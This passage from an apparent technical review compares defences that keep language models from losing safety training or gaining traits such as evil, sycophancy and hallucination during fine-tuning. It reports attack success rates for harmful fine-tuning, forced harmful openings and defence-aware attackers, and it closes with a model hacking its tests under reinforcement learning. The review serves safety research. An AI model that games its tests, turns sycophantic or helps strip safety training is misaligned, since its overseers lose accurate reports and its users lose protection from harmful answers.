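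Qi and colleagues used the same observation to design the defence that Lu and colleagues call DeepAlign. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at token t by

2 / (1 + (π/π₀)^β_t),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to the training token. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it originally was. The constant β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 at positions two to five but 0.89 later in the answer. The model can thus go on learning a task while the openings of its answers change little.

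In Qi and colleagues' own test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 88.9% without this defence and to 4.6% with it. The defence lowered accuracy after fine-tuning on school maths problems from 41.7% to 37.4%.

DeepAlign covers more tokens than SBR but did worse in Lu and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because it slows the model's drift from the original but doesn't pull it back. The factor never reaches zero, so long training can still make harmful openings likely. DeepAlign also acts on the customer's own data, where the whole answer may be a single word. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is why its accuracy on film reviews was 93.1%, compared with 94.6% for plain fine-tuning. But on maths problems it scored 88.0% and plain fine-tuning scored 82.8%.

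Another approach is to extend safety training further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When they forced the model to start with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, it continued harmfully 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before the training. The benefit varies between models. *J-Anchor* (2026) reports that, after this kind of training, attacks with long forced openings succeeded 4% to 18% of the time against Qwen3.5-4B but 56% to 66% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B.

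Other training methods can also change later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method nearly tripled the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before committing to a decision, which moves the effect of safety training from the opening words to the tokens around the decision. Overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so safety still depended heavily on that one point.

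### An independent test

Tian and colleagues included SBR in a comparison of defences published in November 2026. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 600 steps, then tested them on harmful coding requests from three benchmarks. Their own method, SafeHold, adds two terms to the loss, both computed on eight harmful prompts. One is the KL divergence of the first token's distribution from the original model's, and the other trains the model to produce a complete refusal. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model at least partly engaged with.

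| Penalty or added training | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original models, before fine-tuning | 52.0 |
| None | 95.1 |
| SBR | 73.1 |
| KL on the first token | 71.9 |
| KL on the first token, plus training on the first token of a refusal | 61.7 |
| Training on a complete refusal | 43.3 |
| KL on the first token, plus training on a complete refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1 |

SBR did about as well as a KL penalty on the first token alone, as one would expect if the anchored state matters only through that token. Extending the penalty to the rest of the refusal helped far more. Increasing λ didn't make up for leaving those tokens out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate with only the KL penalty was 77% at λ = 0.6, 47% at 1.5 and 92% at 3.

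The test was much harsher than Lu and colleagues' own, because all the training data was harmful and the learning rate was 20 times as high. The original models already engaged with about half the requests, and SBR can only preserve the safety a model starts with, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. From that starting point, SBR prevented about half the damage. The benefit was uneven. On one benchmark, SBR halved the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, from 97% to 48%, but on Mistral 7B the rate was 95% without SBR and 97% with it. Lisa, which did far worse than SBR in Lu and colleagues' tests, did better here, with an average of 47.4%.

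SafeHold's lead may depend on tuning. Its average attack success rate rose from 23% to about 49% when the weight on the refusal training was halved, and to about 38% when it was doubled. Training on complete refusals also leaves unmeasured how the model continues once an answer has departed from the refusal. Qi and colleagues' examples of returning to a refusal address that case more directly.

### From one anchor to other requests

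Lu and colleagues attribute the success of a single anchor to the way the hidden states of harmful prompts cluster together. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, the final hidden states of 100 unseen harmful requests had an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the final hidden state of an anchor prompt about bombs, compared with about 6.8 for 100 harmless prompts. The researchers argue that holding the anchor's state in place also holds nearby states in place, because similar inputs produce similar outputs.

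But the harmless prompts were all film reviews to classify, so they differed from the anchor in format as well as in harmfulness. The model uses the final hidden state only to choose the next token, and it starts its answer to a film review with a different word than it uses to start a refusal. Prompts whose answers begin with the same word would tend to have similar final hidden states even if they had nothing else in common. Harmless questions, such as how to bake bread, would make a better comparison.

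Continuity doesn't guarantee protection for the neighbouring requests either. With fixed weights, sufficiently similar inputs produce similar outputs, but training can change how quickly the output varies between them. Lu and colleagues found that harmful requests still clustered around the anchor after fine-tuning with SBR. This clustering is weak evidence of safety, because harmful and harmless requests can remain separable in a model that complies with both. In three models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned without a defence, new probes separated the two with an AUROC above 0.97, while the models complied with 97% to 98% of one set of harmful requests.

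The fall in the harmful score is better evidence that one anchor protects other requests, although Lu and colleagues took their harmful training examples and test questions from the same dataset. Tian and colleagues trained on general harmful requests and tested on coding requests, so SBR's result may be weaker partly because the training and test requests differed more.

The end of the prompt is at least a sensible position to anchor. In a chat format, it usually contains the markers that open the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted such markers partway through answers and found that activations at the markers separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than those at the answer's own tokens.

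### Control over training

In a summary for general readers, Lu and colleagues write that SBR keeps a model safe "no matter how its internal settings are altered". That can be true only while the provider runs the fine-tuning and includes the penalty, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out. For this reason, *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which studies defences for open-weight models, excludes any stage that requires the provider's control.

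Defences built into the weights before release avoid this requirement but may not last. *HARC* (2026) describes a method that links a model's directions for harmfulness and refusal during safety training. The method's protection disappeared after fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples, while Circuit Breakers gave partial protection until about 400. A third method, RepBend, kept the attack success rate at zero throughout, but only because the model refused nearly everything.

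Even when a provider controls training, customers may know how the defence works. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) raises this concern about a method that freezes the layers where researchers had located refusal. The method's developers tested it on backdoor and ordinary instruction data, but not against an attacker who knew which layers were frozen. SBR also needs to be tested on training data from someone who knows that the penalty covers only the first token of the answer.

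## Removing the training pressure towards the unwanted trait

SBR, like most of the defences so far, keeps training data that favours the unwanted behaviour and tries to block the ways of learning it. A developer can instead change training so that acquiring the trait no longer lowers the loss. This might be more robust because, according to the analysis of re-encoding, a removed concept grows back only because it would reduce the model's remaining error. If something else already removes that part of the error, training doesn't push the model to relearn the concept, even along directions that no penalty covers.

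### Supplying the trait during training

In the two-weight example, the penalty on u₁ failed because u₂ could produce the behaviour instead. Suppose the developer drops the penalty and adds a constant ε to the behaviour during training, so that the loss is (u₁ + u₂ + ε − 1)². After training, the developer removes ε.

| ε | Loss at the start | Behaviour once ε is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
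| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 |

At ε = 1 the loss starts at its minimum, so neither weight moves. The developer doesn't need to know that u₂ exists. At higher values of ε, training adjusts the weights to cancel the excess, and the behaviour ends at a lower level than it started.

Preventative steering applies this idea to a language model. It has three steps:

1. Estimate a vector v for the trait as a difference of means, using answers written under contrasting system prompts.
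2. During fine-tuning, add εv to the activations, for example at one layer and at every token.
3. After fine-tuning, run the model without the vector.

This is the persona-vector steering that nearly eliminated broad misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. Anthropic likens it to a vaccine, because giving the model some of the trait during training makes it less likely to acquire the trait. Its researchers had first tried subtracting the vector after training, which reversed the personality change but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training caused little or no loss of general knowledge.

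*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as explaining a trait away. If the reward r is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, then the term exp(r/λ) in the optimal policy under a KL penalty is a product of factors, one for each concept. If a vector already raises the probability of flattering responses by the flattery factor, the weights have only the other factors left to learn. Inoculation prompting does the same through the prompt, reward shaping subtracts the concept's score from the reward, and filtering removes the examples that contain the concept.

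The argument assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, many of their methods also reduced other kinds, such as tables and emojis.

### What steering does to the gradient

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on overtly evil answers and had a language model score the results from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without a defence, 33.3 with steering at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. The gradient pushed activations towards the evil vector before steering and away from it with steering at ε = 2.

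Strong steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has, as in the lower rows of the table. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil and trained it further on evil data. Its score ended 61 points lower with steering than without. Inoculation with a set of three prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points.

These results complicate the idea of explaining away, because the defence kept improving at steering strengths that raised the loss. Steering lowered the loss on the evil data only up to about ε = 1, and at higher strengths the loss was greater than without steering. The two-weight example shows the same rise, with a starting loss of 4 at ε = 3 and 1 without steering. Mild steering relieves the pressure to learn the trait. Past the point of lowest loss, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so training moves the model away from the trait.

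A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the model wasn't simply learning to misbehave whenever its activations looked unusual. But the defence depended partly on context. Most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so a test with an unfamiliar prompt could make the defence look better than it is.

Steering can also stop a model from learning harmless things. In one test, every evil answer was in capital letters. Without steering, the trained model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% at a steering strength of ε = 2. Strengths of 3 or more nearly eliminated the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

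### Results by trait

Preventative steering works much better for some traits than others. The next table gives Grant and colleagues' scores for models trained on data showing each trait. Steering strengths differ between rows.

| Trait | Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 56.2 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 |
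| Hallucination | Qwen3-4B | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Talking like a pirate | Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 2.5 |

On Qwen3-4B, the gradient pointed away from the hallucination vector even before steering. Training was evidently producing hallucination by some other means, so there was no pressure along that vector for steering to remove. This can't explain the weak result on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering did reverse the gradient along the vector.

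A calculation by Fel and colleagues suggests another possible reason. Suppose a later layer computes w·z + b from an activation z, where b is an adjustable constant. Adding the steering vector τv to every activation raises the output by τ(w·v) on every input. Training can cancel this by lowering b and leaving w unchanged. When the vector is removed after training, the output is lower by the same amount on every input, but it still varies with the concept as much as before. Steering would then work better for a trait that affects every answer, like evil or pirate speech, than for hallucination, where a model should answer some questions and admit ignorance on others. Real networks are not linear, so this explanation is tentative.

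One trait's vector can sometimes protect against another trait. When Grant and colleagues trained on sycophantic data, the evil vector reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. The reverse didn't work, and the sycophancy vector left the evil score at 81.4 even at ε = 5. Overlap between the vectors can't explain the difference, because overlap is the same in both directions and the vectors had similar lengths.

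A measurement on the original model did predict it. Grant and colleagues added one vector to the activations and checked which way the gradient pointed along the other. Adding the evil vector turned the gradient against both traits, while adding the sycophancy vector turned it against sycophancy but left it pointing towards evil. A developer can run this check before fine-tuning, although the hallucination result on Qwen2.5-7B shows that a reversed gradient doesn't guarantee protection.

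A vector can also affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering with a hallucination vector made three models much harder to attack, and changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to weaken refusals, so steering may have partly undone that damage. The paper also found smaller effects for sycophancy, where some safety benchmarks improved and others got worse.

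### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) seems to do the opposite of preventative steering, since it removes the trait's direction during training instead of adding it. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a model normally and find the main directions in which its activations changed. They read the texts that score highest or lowest on each direction and select the directions whose texts relate to misalignment, such as texts about violence or crime. They then fine-tune the original model with these directions projected out of its activations, and remove the projection after training.

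CAFT reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both trained on insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples gave a worse trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, so CAFT wasn't just slowing learning down.

According to the re-encoding argument, projection should leave the training pressure in place and encourage the model to rebuild the concept elsewhere. *Persona Vectors* proposes that CAFT sometimes works because it acts as preventative steering. Projection sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, which isn't necessarily neutral. If the original model's component along the evil direction is −4, projection adds 4, which pushes the model towards evil during training. The paper suggests that this explains CAFT's success against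 evil and sycophancy, where the original components were negative. CAFT did little against hallucination. On this account, CAFT would give no such protection against a trait whose component starts near zero, because projection would add almost nothing.

Follow-up experiments on the CAFT models separated the steering effect from the effect of removing gradients along the chosen directions. Subtracting the projection from the activations but letting gradients pass as usual, which keeps only the steering effect, worked nearly as well as CAFT on one model and not at all on the other. On that second model, removing only the gradients recovered most of CAFT's benefit. Nobody knows what determines which effect dominates.

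Blocking gradients doesn't always help. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer, without steering, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. Forcing that component to point away from evil reduced the score to 0.5. The first result agrees with Nadaf's finding that blocking weight updates along a persona subspace made no difference. CAFT may have done better because its directions came from the change that fine-tuning made, so they covered more of what the model would have learned.

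### Sycophancy from data that doesn't look sycophantic

A developer can't remove the training examples that cause an unwanted trait if none of them looks problematic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in the published training process for OLMo 3 7B. When the user objected to a correct answer to a factual question, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

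The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. In about half of the data, a strong model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen response and a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected one. The strong model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the weak one. Swapping the labels in this half, so that training favoured the weak model's responses, reduced sycophancy to 0.6%. Training had evidently picked up a difference between the two models that spanned the whole dataset.

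Fel and colleagues used this setting to compare defences. A language model judged under 1% of the data to be sycophantic, and found more sycophancy among rejected responses than chosen ones. They aimed to keep the gains from preference training, measured by loss on the pairs and accuracy on six benchmarks, without the rise in sycophancy.

Filtering the data, reward shaping and inoculation prompting all reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less, much as a lower learning rate does. Preventative steering did moderately well. The best method was a Gradient × Input penalty on how much the model's preference between two responses relied on a sycophancy direction. It kept nearly all the gains from preference training and left sycophancy close to its level before that training. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

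After this training, the original direction still detected sycophancy well, but the test was fairly easy. It used stock replies in which the model either apologised and gave in or stood by its answer, so the wording before the answer already revealed the stance. Subtler agreement might have been harder to detect.

### Why the penalty on use succeeded

Fel and colleagues suspect the other methods failed because they need some visible sign of the behaviour in the data. If neither response in a pair is sycophantic, a prompt asking for sycophancy can't explain the difference between them, and a filter can't identify which examples to drop. The penalty acts on the model's computation for every pair, so it doesn't need to detect the behaviour in any of them.

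How much loss reduction the penalty prevented probably matters more for whether the result lasts. The sycophancy direction was almost perpendicular to the average difference between chosen and rejected activations, with a cosine below 0.1. The model could therefore learn most of what the data taught without using that direction. Its final loss was close to that of ordinary training, so there was little pressure to re-encode sycophancy. Consistent with this, the penalty also worked when the direction stayed fixed. In Waterbirds, a fixed direction led the encoder to represent the background elsewhere, but the pressure there was much stronger because the background predicted every training label.

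It is less clear that the model satisfied the penalty by using the sycophancy direction less. Fel and colleagues copied five consecutive layers from the penalised model into the one with ordinary preference training. When the last of the five was at or just above the penalised layer, the resulting model showed about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying single layers from above the penalised layer had no effect, although those layers would be the ones using the direction. The main change was therefore in the output of earlier layers, which can also lower a Gradient × Input penalty. Two other penalties on the direction's use, one that perturbs the component along it and one that swaps that component with another example's, didn't work here.

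Blank and colleagues' findings also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to take chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. When they trained only on the half of the data drawn from a varied pool of models, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with the full dataset. This remedy removes the source of the pressure, but a developer has to know which trait to compare the models on.

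### Knowing what to remove

All these methods except changing the data source need a direction, or at least a prompt, for the trait. CAFT can find candidate directions without examples of the bad behaviour, but somebody has to recognise them. CAFT failed on a task that required the model to tell two kinds of grammar question apart, where kh4dien and colleagues couldn't isolate the right features. They also warn that a model may get around an incomplete set of directions, or generalise badly in unexpected ways.

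The directions can also mix the trait with the task, since ordinary fine-tuning teaches both. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) avoids this in its version of CAFT by taking the directions from a component trained on separate data to express only the unwanted trait. These directions are less mixed with the task, but finding them requires examples of the trait.

Weak or entangled signals are even harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop preference training from making a model sycophantic specifically about physics. Their best method reduced the behaviour on average, but the effect wasn't statistically reliable. They suggest that physics sycophancy was too closely tied to other concepts to remove separately.

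### When the reward pays for the behaviour

Preventative steering works on a fixed dataset because the data contain a limited amount of the trait. Once the vector supplies that amount, adding more of the trait raises the loss. Reinforcement learning has no such limit if the reward favours the behaviour.

Suppose a model hacks its tests with probability p, and hacking earns more reward than honest work by an amount D. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of hacking is

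p(1 − p)D.

At p = 0.1 this is 0.09D. If the developer steers the model towards hacking during training and p rises to 0.5, it becomes 0.25D, so steering nearly triples the pressure it was meant to reduce. Stronger steering brings the gradient close to zero as p approaches 1, but then almost every response is a hack and the model gets almost no practice at solving problems honestly. Unlike with a fixed dataset, the gradient doesn't change sign at any steering strength, so training never reduces the trait.

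This calculation assumes that the model samples its responses with the vector in place, and none of the experiments above tested steering when the reward favoured the unwanted behaviour. But Bhalla and colleagues saw a related problem when they used steering to strengthen refusals while training on preference data that partly taught compliance with harmful requests. The refusal vector lost some of its effect on the model, and they suggest that training had bypassed the intervention. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to account for the data favouring compliance, worked better. Subtracting a detector's score from the reward, as in the Countdown experiments, addresses the problem more directly because it reduces D itself.
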